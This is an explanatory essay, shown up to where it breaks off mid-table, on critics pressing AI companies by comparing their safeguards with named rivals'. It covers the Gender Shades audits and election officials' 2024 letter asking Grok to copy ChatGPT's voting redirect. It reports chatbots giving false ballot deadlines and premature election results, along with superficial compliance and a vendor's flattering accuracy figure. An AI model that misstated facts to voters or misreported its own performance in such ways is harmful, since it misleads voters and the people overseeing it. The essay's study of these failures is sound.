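# Naming rival labs' safeguards: cross-company comparison as informal AI governance

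## What it means to name a rival's safeguard, and why it might work

AI companies still decide for themselves on many of the protections they build into their products. One way critics press for stronger protections is cross-company comparison, a public statement that compares one developer's safeguards with those of named competitors. Officials, journalists and advocacy groups all use it, usually to ask why a company doesn't do something its competitor already does. It is a form of informal governance, which means pressure on companies through publicity, reputation and requests, without a binding rule or penalty.

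Two invented companies will show how it works. Northgate and Larkspur both sell software that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Before Larkspur's software will copy a voice, the speaker has to read a random sentence aloud, live, so a fraudster with a clip from the internet gets nowhere. Northgate accepts any recording. A state consumer-protection official publishes a letter to Northgate's chief executive, describes Larkspur's live check, and asks Northgate to adopt it within sixty days. (US election officials used much this form in 2024, when they asked the maker of the chatbot Grok to copy a feature of ChatGPT.)

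Northgate is the laggard, the developer that lacks the safeguard. The label applies only to that safeguard, and Northgate may well be ahead of Larkspur on others. Larkspur is the named rival. It has to resemble Northgate closely enough that Northgate cannot dismiss the comparison, and it may have had no part in the letter. The live check is the named safeguard, the specific protection that critics want the laggard to adopt. The audience is wider than the letter's addressee, because the official published the letter so that customers, reporters and legislators would read it too. The letter also carries an implied threat that the official may open an investigation or ask for a law, though the official probably leaves both unsaid. An advocacy group that wrote the same letter could threaten only more publicity.

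Three other kinds of pressure resemble cross-company comparison. A critic can attack Northgate alone for selling a voice-copying tool that appeals to fraudsters, and Northgate can answer that every such tool has this problem. A professional body can publish an abstract standard that such tools should verify consent, but every company can then claim to be working towards it. A legislature can pass a binding rule, which Northgate must follow or face fines, even if it disagrees. Cross-company comparison is more pointed than an abstract standard but weaker than a law, since Northgate remains free to refuse. These categories can overlap. A scorecard, which repeatedly rates several companies on the same indicators, turns an abstract standard into a comparison by printing names next to it.

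### The documents that critics compare

A safeguard can be a product feature, like the live check. In AI it is often a document, because outsiders can rarely see much else. Two kinds of document are especially common.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages, partly so that prospective users could compare models. It had headings for intended uses, test data, results for different groups of people, and ethical considerations. Their two sample cards described a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Developers have since gone beyond this template, which has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out. Many now publish a "system card" instead. A system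 card is meant to cover a whole product and a model card the model inside it, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) companies mix the two terms in practice. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past page 200 and lists tests on biological weapons, hacking and child safety, among other topics. Other cards give much less detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found many safety sections with general disclaimers and no account of how anyone had tested the model.

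A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike a model card, which reports on an existing model, a framework sets out how the company will make decisions about future models. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide the typical framework into the threats the company has identified, the tests it will run, the safeguards it requires at each level of capability, and the arrangements for making sure it keeps its commitments. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Frameworks usually include plans for periodic revision, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR. METR's index, *Published company policies*,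 lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Whether frameworks reduce risk is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow them, partly because no standard external audit exists. Graders for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the newer frameworks more complete but wrote that they "have weak teeth".

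### What a rival's name adds

Northgate's stock answers to criticism are that the technology is young, that a live check would drive customers away, and that nobody in the industry runs one. Larkspur runs a live check and is still in business, so the last answer is false and the other two are hard to defend.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical or premature, and gives other companies something concrete to copy. The paper scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. An imaginary framework that matched the highest score any company earned on each criterion would score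 54%, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying what others already do.

Companies have more to copy from each other in some areas than in others. On governance (who decides, who audits, who can object), the companies' combined best practices score 75% and the median company scores 20%. On risk analysis, the scores are 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is adoption, since banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that nobody has invented. Naming a rival can help only with adoption, because some company must already have the safeguard. At most, it can push companies to match the best current practice, which scores 54% overall on this scale.

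The proof of feasibility is also weaker than it looks. No single company has carried out everything in the imaginary framework, and measures that are manageable one at a time may not be manageable together. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find an ambitious promise easier to make because it faces less pressure to act on it. A feature in a working product is better evidence than a paragraph in a policy. Even then, Larkspur may sell mainly to audiobook studios, which do not mind a live check, while Northgate's customers make jokes for social media and would leave if they had to complete one. Larkspur's safeguard is therefore good but inconclusive evidence that Northgate could adopt it too.

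Even if Northgate accepts that the check is feasible, it still needs a reason to pay for it, which could arise in several ways.

Customers are the most obvious group that might respond to these comparisons. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should publish rankings of AI systems on traits such as fairness. They expected the rankings to help buyers choose, make companies compete for the top places, and create trouble with policymakers and the press for the makers of harmful systems. This was a proposal, with no measured effects to report. The argument probably fits business customers best, since a bank that buys Northgate's software has a compliance department that reads such comparisons.

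Staff may matter more than customers at an AI developer, because skilled researchers are scarce and Larkspur is hiring. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. Investors care about legal risk, because once a competitor has closed a known gap, a plaintiff's lawyer can ask why Northgate left it open.

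Fear of regulation works a little differently, because legislators can use the rival's safeguard as a model for a law. A legislator who wants a law on voice copying can describe what Larkspur does instead of designing a new rule. Larkspur has already paid for the check, so it has less reason to lobby against making it compulsory. Northgate might well prefer to adopt its own version before a law requires one.

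Alaga and colleagues combine several of these motives into what they call a "race to the top". Many AI companies want the public to see them as responsible. If outsiders grade their safety frameworks, a company with a poor grade may improve its framework out of embarrassment, and a company with a good grade may improve its framework to be best in class, which would raise standards across the industry. They expect this especially where the grades are public and people see the grading as legitimate. The argument about embarrassment is plausible, but the one about leadership is less convincing, because a company praised for being ahead of slow rivals can stay ahead without improving its framework. Graders can also reward only what they can see, and Alaga and colleagues themselves warn of "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is.

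### Yardstick competition

Economists have formally modeled a related practice for regulating local monopolies such as water and electricity companies. A regulator who sets a monopoly's price to cover its costs gives it little reason to cut them, and usually does not know how low they could go. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. Suppose two water companies supply a unit for 10, and a third, otherwise identical company spends 13. The regulator sets the third company's price at 10, so it loses 3 on every unit. If it cuts its cost to 8, it earns 2. Its own spending no longer affects its price, so it keeps everything it saves, and in Shleifer's model each firm cuts costs by the socially efficient amount.

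Shleifer pointed to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, as a very similar scheme. According to Tangerås (2002), *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, hospitals have since 1983 received a flat rate for each admission, based on the patient's diagnostic group and the nationwide average cost of treating that group. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Yardstick Regulation* explains that such comparisons help the regulator because comparable firms reveal information the regulated firm would rather keep to itself. The official who writes to Northgate likewise doesn't know what a live check costs or how many customers it annoys, but can roughly estimate both from Larkspur's experience.

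Naming a rival's safeguard is only partly like yardstick regulation. No regulator sets Northgate's prices, so it doesn't automatically lose money when it compares badly with a rival. Shleifer's regulator compares identical firms, or adjusts for observable differences between them, while a critic picks the rival that makes the laggard look worst. Safeguards also have to be compared on quality rather than on a number like cost, and yardstick schemes have difficulty with quality.

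Tangerås describes the worry that if the scheme rewards hospitals only for low costs, doctors may send patients home too early, since people with several tasks put their effort into the one that is rewarded. But the evidence Tangerås reviews shows little direct sign that care got worse, possibly because hospitals also earn money by attracting patients. Electricity regulators have met a similar problem. According to Kuosmanen and Johnson (2020), in *Conditional Yardstick Competition in Energy Regulation*, comparing firms on running costs alone gives them a strong incentive to buy too much equipment, because equipment makes their running costs look good. The usual advice is to compare firms on broad measures, such as the total cost of a kilowatt-hour, and avoid narrow ones, such as the cost of maintaining the lines (Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, *Benchmarking or Yardstick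 Regulation*).

Cross-company comparison goes against that advice almost by design. The official asks Northgate for a consent check rather than for fewer stolen voices, which would be the broad measure. A narrow request is useful because anyone can see whether Northgate has complied, but it also gives Northgate a reason to look for the least it can do that will pass as a consent check.

### Ratchet or superficial compliance

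An invented example shows when an imitation safeguard is cheaper than a real one. A real live check costs Northgate 10, and doing nothing costs it 15 in bad publicity. A visible imitation costs 2. It is a box that the customer ticks to declare a right to use the voice, and it lets Northgate announce that it has "introduced consent verification". The tick-box avoids the bad publicity unless somebody exposes it as an imitation, in which case Northgate pays the 15 as well. If the chance of exposure is q, the expected cost of the tick-box is 2 + 15q, so the live check is cheaper only when q is above 8/15, or about 0.53.

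| Cost of bad publicity | Chance of exposure (q) | Do nothing | Tick-box | Live check | Cheapest for Northgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Tick-box |
| 15 | 0.5 | 15 | 9.5 | 10 | Tick-box |
| 15 | 0.6 | 15 | 11 | 10 | Live check |
| 6 | 0.2 | 6 | 3.2 | 10 | Tick-box |
| 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 5.6 | 10 | Tick-box |
| 6 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 10 | Do nothing |

When the loss from bad publicity is only 6, Northgate never adopts the live check, however good the inspection, because it always loses less by ignoring the letter. Better inspection can then backfire, because Northgate drops the tick-box and does nothing once q passes two-thirds.

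Naming the rival can change these numbers. If Northgate can learn from Larkspur's design and build the live check for 7, the threshold for q falls from 0.53 to 0.33. It falls to 0.32 if the public instead punishes a fake more harshly than an omission, with a penalty of 25 for exposure. The example leaves out a lot, including engineers at Northgate who want the live check and would build it regardless.

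It also treats the decision as final, but safeguards cost money to keep. Suppose 4 of the 10 pays for building the live check and 6 for running it each year. A year later, the 4 has already been spent, so Northgate compares the 6 it would save by switching the check off with 15 times the chance that anyone notices. If that chance is below 0.4, Northgate switches the check off.

The same letter could therefore start a ratchet, a process in which each improvement becomes the new minimum and is not later withdrawn. Northgate would adopt the live check, a third company would face two examples instead of one, and Larkspur would look for something new to lead on. The letter could also produce superficial compliance, a change that satisfies the comparison without much reducing the risk that the safeguard was meant to address. Northgate would add its tick-box and the official would announce a success,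 but fraudsters would still get through by ticking the box.

The two can look identical on the day of the announcement, so telling them apart takes measurement. The best evidence would be the same test, run by an outsider before and after the letter. If testers could copy a stranger's voice in 90 of 100 attempts beforehand and can still do it in 85, Northgate has gained only a tick-box. The testers should also try whatever the letter left out, such as the phone app or other languages, because a company that only wants to satisfy the letter will fix only what it mentions. They should test again after a year, when press attention has faded. They should also test companies that received no letter, since if those improved just as much, the letter probably did not cause the change. Researchers have had the data for such studies more often for restaurants, factories and hospitals than for AI.

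The job is harder with documents. Stelling and colleagues could score whether a commitment appeared in a framework, but not how well the company carried it out, and they accept that public grading may encourage promises made for show. They could at least follow changes in wording. Between February and August 2025, the developer xAI revised its framework and changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Such a change might reflect something the company had learned or a retreat, and outsiders have little basis for telling which without a published explanation.

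## The Gender Shades audit of facial analysis, 2018–2019

The best-measured case of cross-company comparison in AI concerns software that labels a photographed face male or female. Companies sold it in packages that could also estimate age or detect a smile. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested the packages sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++, in spring 2017. All three made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. In August 2018, after the companies had seen these results and released new versions, a follow-up audit repeated the test and added Amazon and a small company called Kairos.

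The auditors published each company's error rates on the same faces and let the companies choose how to lower them. This is closer to yardstick regulation than a letter asking companies to copy a particular safeguard would be, and it makes the companies' response much easier to measure.

### A test set made of politicians

A facial analysis system could score well on the test sets of the time while failing badly on darker-skinned women, because the sets contained so few of them. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

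Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women members, and their countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors grouped the first three steps as "lighter" and the last three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

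The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women, they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% respectively, while random guessing would give 50%. No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

Photo quality was one possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The auditors checked this using only the South African members, whose portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. In that group, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women.

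### Private warning, then public names

When security researchers find a flaw in a product, they usually tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, describe how the Gender Shades audit adapted this procedure into "coordinated bias disclosure". The three audited companies received the Gender Shades paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017. (MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page gives the date as 22 December.) A *New York Times* article made the names public on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February.

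IBM replied to the private warning the same day, according to AI News, and later sent results for a new version. Buolamwini presented those results alongside her own. Microsoft said in a short statement that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii had not replied by 6 February.

Raji and Buolamwini also explain why the audit named several companies at once. Some earlier audits had kept vendors anonymous, so the public did not know whom to press. Others had named a single company, which then faced no comparison with its rivals. They argue that if an audit names several competitors and one reacts, the others will feel pressure to react too, to stay competitive and avoid further scrutiny. A comparison also interests the press more than a single bad result does.

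### The August 2018 re-test

Raji and Buolamwini ran all five companies' software on the parliamentary portraits on 21 August 2018. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a system's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best. Day counts start from 19 December 2017.

| Company | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Days to new version |
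|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% | 190 |
| Amazon (not named) | no test | 31.4 | no test | 8.7% | – |
| Kairos (not named) | no test | 22.5 | no test | 6.6% | – |

All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women without losing overall accuracy, though each still did worst on that group. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed in August 2018 much as the named companies had in 2017. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

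### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit reduced disparities far more at the companies it targeted than elsewhere. The numbers are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it.

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so either might have improved a great deal from an even worse start. This objection has limits. IBM's improvement for darker-skinned women, 17.7 points, was the smallest of the three companies tested that year. To match it, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, which is about as bad as random guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is more plausible because IBM started at 34.7%.

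Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share and heavy investment in AI, and companies like that may improve quickly whether or not an audit names them. Comparing them with Amazon, which is just as large, partly addresses this concern. Kairos is an odd choice for the comparison group because the auditors picked it for its public engagement with the first audit. It had heard the criticism and seemed to take it seriously, but its software still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

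IBM's own account weakens the claim that the audit led to its new model. The company told the auditors that it had been working on the new version for nine months, since about spring 2017 and long before the private warning. In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". IBM had an obvious motive to say that it had already spotted the problem. But Puri also described half a million training images and a different neural network, and IBM would have had little time to produce both in the 66 days between the warning on 19 December and 23 February, the day before Buolamwini's conference talk. The audit more probably affected when IBM released the model and how IBM presented it.

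The link is clearer at Microsoft. In June 2018 the company announced an update that it said addressed recent concerns about accuracy across skin tones, and it pointed readers to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had expanded the training and test data, collected new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Rivalry may not have been the main reason for the update, though. Gebru did the audit as a Stanford student but had joined Microsoft's research lab in New York by the time the paper came out, and Microsoft's announcement credited advice from Hanna Wallach, a fairness researcher at the same lab. The auditors were therefore less independent of Microsoft than Raji and Buolamwini's phrase "third-party" implies, and Microsoft had people on its own staff who wanted the repair.

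Face++ improved the most, by 30.4 points for darker-skinned women, and the auditors could find no public explanation in English. Its new version came out one day after Microsoft's, too soon to be a reaction to it. Microsoft's announcement describes the errors as an industry-wide challenge and mentions no competitor. The evidence for competitive pressure, rather than embarrassment, is therefore mostly the timing.

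Companies could also have tuned their software to the test. The auditors did not share the portraits between the two rounds, but their paper explained how to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites, and IBM built something similar. Tuned software would do well on politicians and poorly on everyone else. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested for this in October 2019 with 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. The improvement had carried over to these new faces. On gender, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, which Raji and Buolamwini had named that January.

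At Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, the gap was 19.1 points. This repeated the 2018 pattern with a different unnamed company, and it is probably the best evidence that naming matters. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of companies, and Clarifai also has no earlier baseline.

### IBM's 3.46% and the auditors' 16.97%

IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women. Quartz quoted the company calling this "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy", and eWeek repeated the tenfold figure later in 2018. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97% for the same group, which implies that IBM had roughly halved its error.

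The difference came from which answers each side counted. IBM's software returned a label with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The auditors took whichever label scored higher and counted every face for which the software gave an answer. IBM counted only answers with confidence above 99%.

In an invented example, the software classifies 100 darker-skinned women and gets 17 wrong. It is more than 99% confident in 60 of its answers, 2 of which are wrong. Counting only those 60 gives an error rate of 3.3% and leaves out the other 40 women, 15 of whom were misclassified.

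Such a cut-off affects some groups more than others. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A strict cut-off therefore discards the most answers from the group the software classifies least accurately, which makes the published error rate look better. IBM had also used its own replica of the test set, so different photographs may explain some of the discrepancy. AI News reported that an earlier re-check by Buolamwini put the new version's error rate for darker-skinned women at 16.5%, close to the August figure.

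A cut-off can be reasonable when a customer sends doubtful cases to a human. The error rate among the remaining cases is then the one that matters, provided the vendor also states how many cases it set aside and from which groups. IBM's headline figure omitted this information.

Amazon made a related argument after Raji and Buolamwini published results for its software in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. He objected that gender labelling is a different technology from facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity, and that police should act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), a group of researchers that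 included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio publicly disagreed, arguing that bias in one system is cause for concern about the other. Amazon's recommended 99% threshold is also a weak safeguard if customers can ignore it, and a sheriff's office in Washington County that used the software said it set no confidence threshold, as Biometric Update reported.

Wood's stronger objection was that the auditors had tested the August 2018 version, and Amazon had made what Wood called significant improvements in November. Amazon's own test, on more than 12,000 images, found no significant difference in gender accuracy between six ethnic groups. The celebrity test later that year supports this. But if Amazon had already fixed the problem in November, the January paper cannot have prompted the fix, although competitors' results had been public for nine months by then.

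### What the repair left out

Raji and colleagues also tested how well the software estimated the celebrities' ages. The gap was 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. Microsoft knew of the issue, since it had said in 2018 that it was collecting images with attention to age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to repair only the tasks that the auditors test. Nobody had measured the age gap before the audit, so it may once have been worse. Still, it was about 29 points, compared with a quarter of a point on gender. The gender labels did become more accurate, but the companies seem to have done little beyond the task that the published audit had tested.

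When police use facial recognition, the main worry is a false match rather than an error about gender or age. A false match can send an innocent person to jail, as happened to Robert Williams, whom police arrested in front of his family. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry, on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rate. NIST surveyed the industry rather than re-testing the Gender Shades companies, but its results give little reason to think that better gender labels had brought better matching.

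Making the software more accurate required pictures of more varied faces, and collecting them raised the issue of consent. IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces, which VentureBeat described in 2019 as progress on the bias problem. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had released them under licences that allowed reuse, but neither they nor the people in the pictures had agreed to help train facial recognition. The audit had measured error rates and did not examine how a company might lower them.

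In written testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) warned that face-based tools can be abused however accurate they are, and asked for a moratorium on police use. She added that even small remaining gaps matter at scale. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate would mean about 15,000 mistakes in every million photographs of darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues also point out that software that sorts everyone into male or female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

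In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the companies went beyond repairing their software. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests explain the timing better than the audit does, because all three companies acted in the same month, more than two years after the audit. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) nevertheless traced IBM's decision to Gender Shades, and the audit had given campaigners numbers to use. Shareholders cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies.

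### Later tests

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) reran the celebrity photographs through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Face++'s software. Accuracy on gender had fallen only marginally since 2019, so the improvement had lasted about three years. Accuracy on age had fallen by more than 15% for both Microsoft and Amazon. A different way of scoring age ranges might account for some of Amazon's fall, but not Microsoft's, because Microsoft's software returns a single age.

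Jaiswal and colleagues then degraded the photographs with an ordinary image editor to imitate the grain of a social media filter or the blur of a dirty surveillance camera. On the altered celebrity pictures, Microsoft's accuracy differed by at least 30 points between white and Black people on every task. On altered studio portraits from another dataset, Face++ had a 93-point disparity on gender, with Black women faring worse. Buolamwini and Gebru had called the official portraits of 2017 an optimistic sample because the light was good and the subjects cooperative, and they expected more errors on harder pictures. Nobody had tried degraded images before the audit, so these results cannot show whether the companies had made any progress on them. But a gap of 1.5 points on clean portraits is evidently a poor guide to how the software performs on bad photographs.

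Nobody outside the project can now repeat the original test. The auditors have stopped distributing the parliamentary portraits because European privacy law protects many of them, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded. Two of the three original products are also gone. IBM no longer makes facial analysis software, and Microsoft retired the gender classifier it had spent 2018 improving.

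## Election officials ask Grok to do what ChatGPT does, 2024

In August 2024 five US election officials asked X, Elon Musk's social network, to give its chatbot Grok a feature that ChatGPT already had. This was a more direct request than the facial analysis auditors had made, and sixteen days later X told the officials it had added something close to it. The case is a less clear success for cross-company comparison than it looks, because X had agreed to very little and tests from earlier that year suggest that the feature had not worked reliably in ChatGPT either.

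### The letter to Musk

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok that wrongly listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. Missed deadlines would have kept the Democrats from putting Vice President Kamala Harris on the ballot in those states. None of the nine deadlines had passed. Pennsylvania had until 27 August to send its counties the candidates' names, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk* (2024). Only paying X subscribers could use Grok at the time, but the officials wrote that copies of the answer had reached millions of people.

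Staff of Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, first complained to X privately and received the reply "Busy now, please check back later", according to Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov*. Grok kept repeating the false answer until 31 July. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reported that Simon called X's response a "shoulder shrug".

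On 5 August Simon and his counterparts in Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk. X had corrected the error five days earlier, but the officials wanted protection against future errors. In the letter, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), they accepted that any chatbot will make mistakes. They said OpenAI had responded to this problem by partnering with the National Association of Secretaries of State and programming ChatGPT to direct users who asked about US elections to the association's voting website, CanIVote.org. The officials urged X to adopt the same policy immediately. They also reminded Musk of his 2022 post that the platform needed to become the most accurate source of information in the world.

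The letter contained no threat of a penalty, and officials from the other four states did not sign it. The signatories were also promoting a website that their own professional association runs, though they had good reason to think it reliable.

### A notice above the answers

According to the Minnesota Secretary of State, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told Simon's office on 21 August about a change to Grok, which now displayed a notice before answering questions that contained election-related terms. Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot* that the notice began "For accurate and up-to-date information about the 2024 U.S. Elections" and ended "please visit Vote.gov."

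X copied ChatGPT's feature but directed users to Vote.gov, a federal government website, rather than the site ChatGPT used. In a joint statement, the officials thanked X, called both websites trustworthy and said they hoped for further improvements.

The letter very probably caused the change, since X reported the change directly to the officials who had asked for it. That is better evidence of cause than the Gender Shades auditors had for most of the companies they tested. It is harder to tell whether the mention of ChatGPT mattered. Engadget thought the comparison had shamed X, but X did not comment publicly, and it might have granted the five state officials' request even if they had never mentioned a rival.

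The notice would have done little about the error that started the dispute. Most people who saw the false answer saw a copy on social media, where whoever shared it could easily have cropped out a notice. Vote.gov and CanIVote.org mainly help people register and vote, while the false answer concerned the deadline for naming candidates. The notice also did nothing to make X correct errors faster, although the ten-day delay was one of the officials' main complaints. The officials did not ask X for a contact who would answer election offices within a day.

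Grok kept answering as before below the notice. On election night in November, reporters from TechCrunch asked several chatbots who had won the contested states. Grok named Donald Trump as the winner in Ohio and North Carolina while both states were still counting, according to Inside Telecom's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation*. Trump later won both, but Grok had answered before the results were known. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined to answer. OpenAI had announced on 31 October that ChatGPT would refer people who asked about results to news agencies or election boards. So within three months of the letter, Grok was again behind ChatGPT, which had added a new election safeguard.

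The largest omission was images. X users were flooding the platform with fake pictures of Harris and Trump made with Grok, and Fernando noted that the new notice did not seem to address them. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* pointed out that OpenAI's image generator had rules against making pictures of politicians. OpenAI later estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and the sitting president in the month before the election. The officials could have named this safeguard in the same letter. X would have given up much more by adopting it, since Grok's loose image rules were part of its appeal. Those rules led to a far bigger dispute in 2026.

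The officials could have cited the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which X had signed alongside leading AI companies at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, but they did not. The accord addressed people who use AI to deceive voters, for instance with faked pictures or recordings, rather than chatbots that get a deadline wrong. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to OpenAI about the accord in May, the reply from Makanju (2024), the company's vice-president of global affairs, began with tools for tracing where images and audio come from. The accord therefore covered Grok's fake images of candidates much better than its false deadlines.

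### Why X could easily agree

The officials had asked X for a sentence and a link. X could add them by checking questions for election-related words, which is one of the simplest filters to write, whereas Microsoft had to retrain its gender classifier. Any reporter with a subscription could check in a minute whether X had complied. X could also hardly call the idea unworkable, because its best-known competitor had already announced it.

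The request also did not require X to give up Grok's selling point. X had advertised a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and Grok could still answer them with a notice above its response.

The officials could have cited Gemini, which had a stricter safeguard than ChatGPT. Google had said in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, and Gemini was directing people to Google Search instead. If the officials had asked X to copy Gemini and X had agreed, Grok would not have answered the ballot question at all, provided the filter caught it. A notice leaves the wrong answer in place and relies on the reader to click through to a better source. X would probably have refused to copy Gemini, though, since Musk had promoted Grok as a chatbot that answers questions others decline.

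In the voice-copying example, Northgate was tempted to build an imitation because the real safeguard cost five times as much. For X, the real safeguard was about as cheap as an imitation, so it had no reason to fake one. But a safeguard this cheap may not protect voters much more than an imitation would.

### Did the redirect work at ChatGPT?

OpenAI (2024) had announced on 15 January that ChatGPT would send users to CanIVote.org when they asked "certain procedural election related questions", such as where to vote. In their letter to Musk, the officials described the redirect more broadly, as a response to questions about US elections. Under OpenAI's wording, someone who asked ChatGPT in July whether Harris could still get on the ballot might not have received a link.

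On 25 January, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They asked five models the same 26 questions a voter might ask and rated the 130 answers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Asked how to register in Nevada, four of the five models overlooked the state's election-day registration, so a resident who believed them might have stayed at home. Asked where to vote in a majority-Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed.

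OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate of the five by a wide margin. When asked where to vote, it declined to list polling places and linked to official sources, and one rater wrote that other bots should do the same. The secretaries of state made the same comparison six months later. But none of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org.

OpenAI had announced its policy only ten days before. The testers had connected to the models through APIs, the interfaces developers use to build products, rather than through the public chatbots. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" for that reason, and Anthropic said its own election notice would not appear through the API. The objection was fair regarding consumer chatbots, but voters also use these models inside other companies' apps.

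Proof News therefore repeated the exercise in March on the free consumer versions, using six questions the companies had already seen. It published the results in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

| Company | Stated policy | What its chatbot did in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Send voters to CanIVote.org | Never linked to it |
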